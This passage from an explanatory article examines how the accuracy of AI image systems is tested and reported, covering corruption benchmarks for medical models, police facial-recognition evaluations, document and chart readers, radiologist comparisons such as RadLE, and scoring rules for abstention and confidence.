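The mean corruption error is the average over the seven faults, multiplied by 100. A score of 70 means the model makes about 70% as many errors as CLIP.

A model can score well relative to CLIP and still make many errors. Imam and colleagues made their own model, RobustMedCLIP, by training about 1% of an existing medical model's parameters on a tenth of the clean training images. On blood cells, its mean corruption error was 70, meaning its error rate on damaged images was about 70% of CLIP's. But CLIP was wrong about 82% of the time on those images, so RobustMedCLIP was still wrong 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% on clean images to an average of 42.7% on damaged ones, ranging from 67.6% with altered brightness to 19.1% with impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image.

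A model can also look robust to image damage because it could not do the task on clean images either. CLIP's accuracy on blood cells was 17.8% on clean images and 18.4% on damaged ones. On a set of 156 breast images, a medical model called UniMedCLIP scored exactly 73.08% on the clean images and on every kind of damage, most likely because it gave the same answer each time. It had the best mean corruption error on that set, 64.7, ahead of RobustMedCLIP at 78.7. Reporting the accuracy on clean images and the score for always giving the most common answer would reveal this problem.

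*When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university, reports that the existing models' errors more than doubled on average when images were damaged. The paper's tables don't support that, because most of those models already made so many errors on clean images that damage hardly changed their scores.

### When an artificial fault can stand in for a real one

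Raza Imam, the paper's first author, gives the example of a retinal scan blurred by a slight movement of the patient's head. A program that blurs clean scans may imitate that fault reasonably well. It imitates breathing during a chest X-ray less well, because breathing blurs the diaphragm and leaves the spine fairly sharp, while the program blurs both. Zoom blur, another fault in the ladder, imitates a camera lens zooming during the exposure, but an X-ray machine has no such lens.

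The best available survey of this problem concerns text. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested medical uses of language models with altered or misleading prompts. They judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly have supplied such input. Only 11 studies passed, three were mixed and 19 failed. Fifteen of the failed studies used deliberately deceptive prompts. The other four used input that fits no clinical process or swapped a basic fact about the patient, such as their sex. Nineteen of the 33 studies involved medical experts, but only eight of those passed.

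Chang and colleagues accept a missing test result if the record describes it as unknown, as a real record might, but not if researchers replace it with an artificial placeholder. The X-ray equivalent might be to accept an image that cuts off the top of a lung because the patient was badly positioned, but not one with a black square over it. Lotfinia and colleagues did black out areas of images, but to see whether a model used them. Chang and colleagues consider unrealistic tests useful for finding a system's worst weaknesses, but not for predicting how it will perform in ordinary use.

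Radiology departments could check whether an artificial fault is realistic. Radiographers sometimes reject a blurred X-ray and take another a few minutes later, which gives a blurred and a sharp image of the same patient. A tester could artificially blur the sharp image and compare the software's errors on it with its errors on the rejected one. If the two error rates were close over a few hundred patients, and the software tended to fail on the same patients, the artificial blur would be a reasonable substitute for real blur.

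Some real changes affect more than image quality. Patients who need a portable X-ray are often sicker, may be lying down and may have tubes across the chest. Adding noise to an upright patient's X-ray does not reproduce these differences.

### What external validation adds, and what it misses

A test on a random sample of a hospital's own cases gives an error rate for a specific population, such as adults who had a chest X-ray there last year. Tests on artificially blurred images can't provide this rate by themselves, because they show how often the software fails at each level of blur but not how often each level occurs. Theoretical bounds on error under distribution shift are far too loose to provide it either. A hospital that recorded how often its images were blurred, and how badly, could reweight the test results to match, provided that the artificial blur was realistic.

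Not every outside dataset gives such a rate. The neck-fracture study had equal numbers of patients with and without a fracture, so it can't show what share of alarms would be correct in an emergency department. Moffett and colleagues included only lumps that doctors had already chosen to biopsy, and the iCAD images with usable outlines were almost all of cancers, so these results are of little use for judging performance on ordinary screening mammograms.

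Even a good random sample contains few cases of rare conditions. If a condition affects one patient in 2,000, a sample of 1,000 patients has a 61% chance of containing no cases. The software's score would then be the same even if it always missed the condition. To measure sensitivity for that condition, the tester has to collect known cases, probably from several hospitals, and report the results for them separately.

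External validation also goes out of date. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* reports that a model's AUC fell from 0.76 on its original test set to 0.67 on a larger, more recent one. The researchers considered several possible causes, including changes in vaccination, patients' ages and the severity of disease. A hospital that plans to replace its scanner faces a similar problem, because it has no images from the new machine on which to test the software. It could ask for images from a hospital that already uses that model of scanner, or adjust the contrast of its own images to match the new machine's settings. Either would give it some warning of problems, but it would still need to retest the software on its own patients once the scanner was running.

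## Police photographs, identity checks, scanned documents and charts

Police forces don't choose the cameras that film suspects, whereas a hospital can retest its software when it buys a new scanner. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the UK's national police system lists CCTV, mobile phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as typical sources of images. Software compares these images with photographs taken on arrest, so the two often differ in sharpness, angle and lighting.

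### How a one-to-many face search works

The image of the unknown person is the probe, and the collection of known faces is the gallery.

1. The software finds the face in the probe and converts it into features.
2. It compares those features with the features of every gallery photograph and gives each pair a similarity score.
3. It ranks the gallery photographs by score and drops those below a threshold, if the operator has set one.
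4. It returns the remaining photographs, up to a maximum number, for officers to examine.

Two rates describe the software's accuracy. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false-match rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone. Without a threshold, the false-match rate is 100%, because the software always returns its best candidates. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

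False matches also become more common as the gallery grows, because each added photograph is another chance of a coincidental resemblance. If each comparison of two strangers has an independent probability p of producing a false match, a search of N photographs produces at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) cites a false-positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition and compares it with 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. The face recognition figure comes from a test of one-to-one comparisons. At that rate, 16% of searches of a 180,000-photograph gallery would produce at least one false match, and a search of 19 million photographs would produce about 19. Real comparisons aren't independent, since some faces resemble many others, but the error rate for single comparisons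 still doesn't show how reliable a large search is.

When the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested Corsight's live facial recognition software, false matches became more common as the list of faces grew. The false-match rate was about 1 in 57,000 with a list of 1,800 faces and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000, while the hit rate stayed at 89%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

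### What NIST's rankings measure

NIST, the US standards institute, runs the best-known evaluations of face search. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. They describe these photographs as reasonably well controlled, and also used three smaller, less constrained sets. In July 2024, the trade publication ID Tech Wire reported in *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* that NEC's software missed 0.15% of people at a false-match rate of 0.1%.

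UK police forces run about 25,000 searches a month on the national database. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, at most 25 of those searches would return a false match. But a rate measured on controlled portraits may not hold for stills from a shop camera.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, announced that it came first in most of NIST's latest search tests, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported that it made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry did. These results help buyers compare vendors, but they aren't error rates. A 40% reduction could take misses from 0.5% to 0.3% or from 10% to 6%, and a police force would have to treat those two systems very differently.

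### The test of the UK police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that UK police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory recruited 401 people, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. It searched for their faces in a gallery of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

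| Threshold | Hit rate | False-match rate, everyone | False-match rate, Black women | False-match rate, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The 9.9% false match rate for Black women is based on only 60 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%. Even the lower end is far above the rates of 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people as a whole. The rate for Asian people was 4.0%. At a threshold of 0.90 the false matches disappeared, but the hit rate fell to 83% for Black men while staying at 99% for Asian men. Raising the threshold therefore replaced a difference in false matches with a difference in misses. A miss is a failure to identify the person in the probe image, whereas a false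 match can draw someone else in the gallery into an investigation.

The Home Office says the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. Judging by the laboratory's results, that setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match.

Police search about 19 million custody images, roughly 106 times as many as in the test. If the extra images had the same mix of people and comparisons were independent, a false-match rate of 2.7% would rise to 94%, and the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19%. These are rough projections, and the mix in the police database is certainly different. The laboratory built its gallery from equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In the arrest figures it cites for those groups, white men made up 69% of arrests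 and Black women 1%. Since most false matches belong to the same group as the person in the probe, white men may have far more lookalikes in the real database than in the test. That could make the gap between groups narrower than in the table, but only a test on the full database would show by how much.

Police raised the threshold after seeing the laboratory's findings. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that both false and successful matches fell, and that police leaders lowered the threshold again in November 2024, the same month they told chief constables of the change. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had complained of getting fewer potential suspects. This drop is a poor measure of harm to investigations because it includes false matches that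 officers are better off without. To judge the harm, the forces would have needed to know how many correct identifications they had lost.

Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the tested version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since. The updates are a fair defence of Cognitec's current product, but the police were still using the 2020 version.

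The replacement did much better. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every search returned the right person and none returned a false match at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 (each vendor has its own scale). Accuracy therefore did not differ between groups within that range, but it did outside it. At a much stricter threshold of 7727, the hit rate was 97.4% for Asian people, 95.2% for white people and 92.5% for Black people.

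A perfect score on 401 people is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.7%, if each person counts as one independent case. A larger problem is that the photographs were easy, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers retook any that were blurred. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that police probe images vary in quality and that the threshold may need adjusting for this. The test is therefore good evidence about sharp photographs, but it doesn't establish that the range from 3052 to 3981 is error-free for CCTV stills.

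### Blur, low resolution, angle and lighting

Cuellar and colleagues tested ArcFace, an open face-recognition model, on synthetic faces degraded in steps. They varied blur, resolution, head angle, brightness and contrast, one at a time. In each of 256 runs, they searched for 167 probe faces in a gallery of 167, with about half of the probes missing from the gallery.

Misses rose as the images got worse, most steeply with blur and low resolution. Turning the head also raised them considerably, while brightness and contrast had smaller effects. False matches did the opposite and were most common when the probe was close to its original quality, although low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many. The highest false-match rate was about a twentieth of the highest miss rate. Black women tended to have higher rates of both errors. (The paper's discussion section also states that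 both kinds of error increase with degradation, which contradicts its own results for false matches.)

Bhatta, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, found instead that blur or low resolution in the probe image can significantly increase false matches. They warn that accuracy could collapse when police compare surveillance images with ID-quality photographs. Differences in how the systems select candidates may explain part of the disagreement. If a system returns only faces above a fixed similarity threshold, blur can lower the probe's similarity to every face, so the system returns fewer strangers. If it always returns its best candidate, blur can make it rank a stranger above the right person. An investigator who lowers the threshold because a blurred probe returned nobody moves closer to the second situation.

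Cuellar and colleagues' miss rates are probably lower than police would see in practice. Each degraded probe was an edited copy of the same picture in the gallery, whereas a real suspect may have aged, grown a beard or changed expression since the gallery picture was taken. Their gallery was also tiny, and they changed only one factor at a time, while a night-time still can be dark, blurred and taken from above. They conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods even in the worst conditions. That conclusion isn't well supported for searches of millions of photographs, given these limits and the one-to-one error rate in their comparison table.

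The stored photographs that a facial recognition system searches can also be poor. A report covered in the BBC's *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software* found that most of Police Scotland's custody photographs were too low in quality for new matching services.

The evidence on this point is thinner than in medicine, where a CT scan or biopsy can often settle whether X-ray software was right. When a police search returns nobody, the force usually can't tell whether the software missed the person or the person wasn't in the gallery, so measuring misses requires people whose identities are known. The NPL's volunteers also supplied video, and a tester could take stills from such footage at several distances and search for them in a custody gallery. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) measures facial resolution by the number of pixels between the eyes. Reporting the test results by that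 measure would let police see which of their own images the test covers.

### Live cameras

Two tests of the same live facial recognition system show how much test conditions can matter. Essex Police used Corsight's software to look for people on a watchlist in passing crowds. The Biometric Update report gives the software's hit rate as 89% in a National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test and 50.7% in a University of Cambridge field experiment, both at a threshold of 55. The field experiment sent 188 actors past the cameras, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The NPL reused footage from its 2022 tests for other police forces.

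Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that both studies found that environmental conditions had an effect. These conditions are a plausible reason for the 38-point gap, but the studies also used different people and cameras, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to them. For an officer in Essex, the Cambridge figure seems the better guide because it comes from the force's own deployments.

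Suppose 100,000 people walk past a face-recognition camera, including 20 who are on a watchlist of 18,000. With a hit rate of 89% and the laboratory's false-match rate of 0.017%, the system finds 18 of the 20 and raises 17 false alerts, so about half the alerts are correct. With a hit rate of 50.7% and the same false-match rate, it finds ten, and 37% of the alerts are correct. UK policy requires fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces. A system at that limit would raise 100 false alerts, and even with a hit rate of 89%, only 15% of its alerts would be correct.

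Essex Police had earlier reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. That figure doesn't include wanted people who walked past undetected. Campaigners also objected that the force had justified its planned threshold of 0.6 or above with the laboratory's test of NEC's software, although Essex uses Corsight's. Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable, so the NEC result couldn't support a claim about Corsight's product.

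Group differences also vary between systems. Corsight's software identified Black men more often than any other group (94%, versus 86% for white men, in the NPL's test), whereas Cognitec's had identified Black men least often at its strictest setting. The Cambridge researchers considered the difference statistically significant, but the NPL did not.

### Remote identity checks

When someone opens a bank account on a phone, software typically compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The comparison is one-to-one, so the gallery problem doesn't arise. The software must also check whether the document is genuine and whether a live person is in front of the camera.

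A low false-match rate between strangers means that a random stranger will rarely pass as the customer, but a fraudster may use a forged document or an artificial face. New kinds of fakes appear after the test, and no sample of known fakes can establish the detection rate for them, just as an X-ray test on adults can't establish the miss rate for children.

Testers can at least measure how well detection carries over between the kinds of fake they already have, by training the detector on all kinds but one, testing it on the kind left out, and repeating this for each kind. Suppose the detector catches 98% of fakes in each of nine kinds but only 40% in the tenth. Its average is about 92%, but fraudsters can choose their method, so the bank should plan around the 40%. Because software that rejected everyone would catch every fake, the bank should also report how many genuine customers the check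 rejects.

Outsiders can rarely repeat such tests, because banks can't publish their customers' documents and have good reason to keep details of successful fraud private. Hospital archives are also confidential, but banks have the added problem that fraudsters design new kinds of fraud to get past the software.

### Scanned accounts and receipts

A document reader can have an impressive score for single fields and still get most documents wrong. If it reads 99% of fields correctly and errors are independent, the chance that a 100-field document contains at least one error is

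1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

| Accuracy per field | 20-field documents with an error | 100-field documents with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

For 95% of 100-field documents to be free of errors, the reader could make only about one error in 1,950 fields.

Errors tend to cluster in certain documents, which greatly lowers the share of documents that contain one. Suppose one document in 40 is badly scanned and the reader gets 40 of its 100 fields wrong, while it reads the other 39 documents perfectly. Accuracy is again 99% per field, but only 2.5% of documents contain an error. A customer can't tell from the field score whether errors are clustered or spread out, so a vendor should report accuracy both per field and per document. If the errors do cluster on bad scans, the vendor could also send those scans to a person and remove most of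 the errors.

Arithmetic checks can catch some of the errors a model makes when reading a balance sheet. If it takes a 3 for an 8 in one line, the column no longer adds up. But if it misses the words "in thousands" at the top of the page, every figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the totals still agree. The totals also agree if it copies last year's column instead of this year's. A test should therefore separately count the errors that pass arithmetic checks, since these are the ones likely to reach an analyst. The size of an error also matters, because a lost minus sign can turn a loss into a profit, while a wrong final digit may change nothing.

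Finance is easier to test than medicine in one respect, because a company's original electronic file gives the correct answers. A tester can print the file, then crease, photocopy and rescan the pages to produce a corruption ladder, a set of copies with increasing levels of real damage. Answers from every copy can be reliably checked against the original.

A model that has read about a large company's results could give the correct revenue even if it can't read the page. To check for this, a tester can change a few figures in the file before printing it and see whether the answers change too. Testing on newly filed accounts is a weaker safeguard, because a model might guess from the previous year's figures.

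### Charts

Tables often print their figures, but a reader may have to estimate a chart's values from the height of a bar or the position of a line. A claim about chart reading therefore needs a stated tolerance, and a generous one can hide serious mistakes. Suppose profit rose from 100 to 104 and the system reads the bars as 104 and 100. A test with a 5% tolerance would mark both readings correct, even though the system reported a fall instead of a rise. The test should score the direction of change as well as the values.

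Models had trouble with crossing lines in BabyVision and layered shapes in Percept-V, which suggests that chart-reading tests should include charts with several share prices or overlapping areas. To find out whether these features cause errors in a current product, a bank could use software to draw charts in its house style from known figures, with and without these features, and compare the errors. To estimate the product's error rate in use, the bank would still need to test it on a random sample of the charts its analysts read.

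## Comparisons with human experts, and whether systems know when to abstain

A system's error rate doesn't show whether a person would have done better on the same images. A vendor that says its software reads scans as well as a radiologist needs a reader comparison, which scores radiologists and the software on the same cases against a reference diagnosis. Some newer comparisons also let the system abstain, meaning it declines to answer and passes the case to a person.

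### How a reader comparison works

If the organisers of a comparison pick rare and difficult scans instead of a random sample, the result shows only how people and software compare on scans like those.

Comparisons with radiologists need a reference diagnosis more reliable than the radiologists' own, such as a biopsy result, not just another radiologist's reading of the same image.

Human experts and the AI system should receive the same material and answer in the same form. This can put the experts at a disadvantage, because radiologists, for example, normally have the patient's history, earlier scans and every slice of a CT. If the organisers withhold these because the system can't accept them, the comparison is even but doesn't measure how well radiologists perform at work.

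A model may answer differently when given the same image again, so the organisers should run it several times. Human readers vary too, and the average of a few may differ noticeably from the average of the profession.

### The first version of Radiology's Last Exam

In September 2025, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025), which compared five AI models with four board-certified radiologists and four trainees on 50 difficult X-rays, CT images and MRI images. Two radiologists picked the cases from submissions by colleagues at several institutions, and kept only those with a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Neither the humans nor the models received a clinical history. Each gave one diagnosis per case, which earned 1 mark if it matched the reference and 0.5 if it was partly right.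 The markers didn't know who had given each answer, and the lab ran every model three times.

| Reader | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% | 75–90% |
| Trainees | 45% | 39–52% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 20–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 19–39% |
| o3 | 23% | 14–33% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 6–19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 0–3% |

The radiologists' lead over GPT-5 is far too large to be luck, and it refutes any claim that the GPT-5 of August 2025 could match a radiologist on every scan, but we can infer almost nothing from it about routine work. Suppose one scan in 50 at a hospital is as hard as these. Two programs that each scored 30% on the hard scans would get the same result on RadLE, but if one scored 99% on the rest and the other 70%, they would be right 97.6% and 69.2% of the time overall. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the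 cases to find the models' limits, not to represent a routine mix. Every case also had a definite diagnosis to find, so the test can't measure how often a model reports disease in a healthy patient.

Datta and colleagues also read GPT-5's explanations for its answers. In one case, GPT-5 missed a ureterocele (a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder) and reported cysts in kidneys that looked normal. In another, it correctly described overinflated lungs but then called the X-ray normal, so the mistake was in its conclusion, not its reading of the image. The researchers describe perceptual errors as prevalent but give no counts. The answer format may also have lowered GPT-5's score. It found both abnormal joins between the bones of a foot but gave only one as its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

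### Did Gemini overtake the trainees?

Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% on the same 50 cases in a single run through Google's website. Three runs through the API scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50, an average of 57%.

The improvement over GPT-5's 30% is large, and Google is unlikely to have trained on the cases because the lab has kept them private. The win over the trainees is much less certain, because the difference between 51% and 45% is three marks out of 50 and the trainees' confidence interval includes 51%.

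The trainees' 45% may also be wrong. The original paper breaks down their scores by type of scan: 57% for CT, 58% for MRI and 53% for X-rays. No average of those three figures can be as low as 45%, and weighting them by the number of cases gives 56%. (The radiologists' figures have a smaller discrepancy, averaging 86.5% instead of 83%.) If the trainees scored 56%, Gemini's web run did worse than they did and its API runs did about as well. The safest conclusion is that Gemini 3.0 Pro was roughly level with four trainees on 50 hard cases.

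### Version 2.0 and its scoring rule

The prompt in the first version told models not to express uncertainty, so they had to give a diagnosis even when it was a guess. Version 2.0, released in July 2026, let people and models answer "I don't know" and asked them to rate their confidence in any diagnosis they gave. It tested 16 models on 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, the strongest models were nearly level with the radiologists, and Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model.

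Suvrankar Datta, who founded the lab, explained the scoring in an interview with ReachMD, a medical broadcaster. A reader rates each answer from 0 (a guess) to 4 (very confident), and the rating is added to the score if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. "I don't know" scores zero. Under that rule, the maximum for 200 cases is 800 points, less than the radiologists scored. Multiplying every score by 2.5 would give the published maximum of 2,000, but neither Datta nor The Decoder mentions such a step.

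Whatever the scale, a rule with equal gains and losses has a flaw. Suppose a reader has a probability p of being right and states confidence k. The expected score is

p × k − (1 − p) × k = k(2p − 1).

If p is above one half, the bracket is positive and the score rises with k, so the reader should always claim full confidence. If p is below one half, the reader should abstain or choose 0. The levels in between never give the best expected score. If two readers each have a 60% chance of being right on every case, one who always chooses 4 averages 0.8 points a case, while one who always chooses 2 averages 0.4. The rule lowers the expected score of readers who guess confidently when they are probably wrong, but also of readers who express doubt about answers that are probably right.

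This makes the 231-point gap between the radiologists and Claude Fable 5 hard to interpret. At ten points a case, it could come from 23 cases in which the model was wrong at full confidence and the radiologists said they didn't know. But the same two scores could also come from both sides answering every case at full confidence, with the radiologists right 74.7% of the time and the model 69.0%. The model would then be slightly less accurate but no worse at abstaining when it should.

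The pattern of answers is better evidence about overconfidence. The Decoder reports that several top commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and that open-weight and specialised medical models tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a separate index of how well models refer uncertain cases to a specialist.

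### When a system should answer

The right threshold for answering depends on what an error costs. Let g be the gain from a correct answer and c the cost of a wrong one, both measured against passing the case to a person. Answering is worthwhile when

p × g − (1 − p) × c > 0, which rearranges to p > c/(c + g).

Suppose an accounts tool saves a clerk two minutes with each correct figure, and each wrong figure takes two hours to trace. The tool should fill in a figure only if it is more than 120/122, or about 98.4%, likely to be right. RadLE's rule sets c equal to g, which gives a threshold of 50%. That is too low for most medical uses, where the harm from a wrong diagnosis can far outweigh the time saved by a correct automatic one.

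Passing a case to a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the person is right with probability q, their time costs t, and a right answer is worth V more than a wrong one, the system should answer when its own probability of being right, p, is greater than q − t/V. Radiologists scored 83% on the first RadLE, so on similar cases, if a reading costs a twentieth of V, the system should answer when p is above about 78%. The person's accuracy, q, has to be measured on the cases the system would pass on, because those may be hard for people too.

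The same arithmetic can repair the scoring rule. Each step up in confidence should risk more than it can gain.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know | 0 | 0 | below 50% |
| Low | +1 | −1 | 50–75% |
| Medium | +2 | −4 | 75–90% |
| High | +3 | −13 | above 90% |

For example, moving from medium to high confidence adds 1 point if the answer is right and subtracts 9 more if it is wrong, so the move raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 9/(9 + 1) = 90%. A reader who knows this rule gets the best expected score by reporting confidence honestly.

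All of these thresholds assume that the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose a correct answer gains g and a wrong one loses 9g. At 95% confidence, the expected gain is 0.5g per answer. But if the software is right only 80% of the time, it loses an average of 1.0g per answer, and the hospital would do better to switch it off. Some benchmarks collect the data needed to check calibration. For its leaderboard on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, Scale AI asks models for a confidence estimate with each answer.

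### Error against the share of cases answered

A system can lower its error rate by answering fewer cases, so neither its error rate nor its coverage, the share of cases it answers, means much alone. To see the trade-off, a tester ranks the cases by the system's confidence and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The tester then plots those error rates against coverage.

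| Most confident cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |

If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the error rate would be about 8% at every coverage. Here, a hospital that passed the 200 cases the software was least confident about to a radiologist would avoid 60 of the software's 80 errors.

*RadRef* (2026), which introduces a way of scoring radiology reports, shows why coverage matters. It treats an image model as confident about a finding when the model puts the probability of that finding at 75% or more, or at 25% or less. RadVLM-7B never confidently ruled out a finding that was in the radiologist's report, whereas MedGemma-27B had a confident false-negative rate of 17.5%. But RadVLM-7B was confident about only 6.5% of findings, compared with 55.2% for MedGemma-27B. MedGemma-4B also had no confident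 false negatives, though its AUC was only 0.587, not far above guessing. A model can avoid confident false negatives by rarely being confident that a finding is absent.

Testers also need to separate unnecessary abstention from misreading. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) criticises a common score that gives zero whenever a model declines an answerable question, because a low score could mean either that the model was too cautious or that it extracted the wrong words. It leaves abstentions out of its own measure of extraction.

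Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) used this measure to compare ways of deciding which cases to reject on 15 synthetic datasets. The paper's own method had an average rank of 2.47. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are, averaged 4.47, not much better than rejecting cases at random (5.27). The datasets weren't medical images, and ranks don't show how many errors each method avoided. Still, a vendor that offers abstention should state which confidence measure it uses and test that measure.

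The area under the risk-coverage curve also includes levels of coverage that a hospital would never use. The overall error rate, meanwhile, can hide missed disease. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and the software confidently calls 900 X-rays normal, including ten of those 40, and abstains on the rest. Its error rate on the cases it answered is 1.1%, but it has missed a quarter of the collapsed lungs. A claim about software that abstains should include the software's coverage and the number of diseased patients it wrongly cleared.

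### Confidence on unfamiliar images

A hospital has to set its confidence threshold using images it already has, and the software applies that threshold to new ones. If both the confidence scores and the errors change at a new site, the software may answer as many cases as before with several times the error rate.

When a system relies on a shortcut, such as looking for chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, its confidence comes from the same misleading cue as its answer. It is therefore likely to be highly confident when it misses a collapsed lung in an untreated patient, who has no drain, so abstaining when confidence is low won't catch the error.

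The experimental evidence is mostly indirect. Yu and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to which models were more accurate on tumour slides, but a model's confidence could still separate its own good answers from its bad ones. Some models also confidently describe missing images, which is another bad sign. The confident errors in RadLE 2.0 show that models can be overconfident on hard cases, but those cases weren't necessarily unlike the models' training images.

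The direct test would be to plot a model's curves for a familiar hospital and a new one side by side, which none of these studies does. A hospital could draw the second curve from its own labelled cases, though it would need a fair number. If the software answers 300 of them and gets six wrong, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%.

### Do larger models make more confident errors?

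Yesil (2026), in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*, reported in December that making clinical language models larger, or giving them more text and computing time, raises both average accuracy and the risk of confident errors. The article cites a study in *npj Digital Medicine* which, judging by the description, is almost certainly *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). According to its abstract, safety did not track gains in accuracy, which is a weaker claim than Yesil's.

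Wind and colleagues gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labelled the wrong options that could lead to serious harm, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. The researchers measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and scoring how consistently the model chose the same option, with 1 for complete agreement. They called a high-risk error "dangerous overconfidence" if this score was at least 0.80. The last column divides the rate of such errors by the rate of all high-risk errors.

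| Material given with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | Share of high-risk errors made confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 67% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 62% |
| The same, plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 66% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 59% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 78% |

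Models given the question alone made confident, harmful errors at an average rate of 8.0%, and none of these additions raised that rate. The multi-step search comes closest to Yesil's paradox, since it was more accurate than the single search but also led to more of these errors. The clinician's explanation had by far the largest effect, but the clinician knew the correct answer when writing it, so a hospital couldn't supply such an explanation in practice.

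The variation between models doesn't establish a link between size and dangerous overconfidence either. The material supplied accounted for 38% of the variation in overconfidence of this kind and model family for 17%, but a family such as Qwen or Llama contains both small and large models. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee safety, according to the study's abstract and summary of findings, but neither shows that larger models make more confident errors than smaller ones.

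The results are more worrying for abstention than for scale. With no extra material, the models' average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. If each model had abstained whenever its confidence was below 80%, about two-thirds of the high-risk errors would have remained. Polling several models wouldn't necessarily help, because the worst errors were concentrated in a few questions. On one, 33 of the 34 models (97.1%) chose a high-risk option. Wind and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern holds for questions with images.

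A radiologist who checks the system's answers may catch some of its confident errors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest-imaging study in which more expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Better explanations from the model made readers more likely to accept its suggestions, whether correct or incorrect.

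## Trials and systems in use

Reader comparisons and archive tests use existing images. In a clinic, a nurse first has to take the photograph, and someone then has to act on the software's result. One of the best-documented examples of clinical use is Google's software for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes if it isn't treated in time.

### Diabetic eye screening in Thailand

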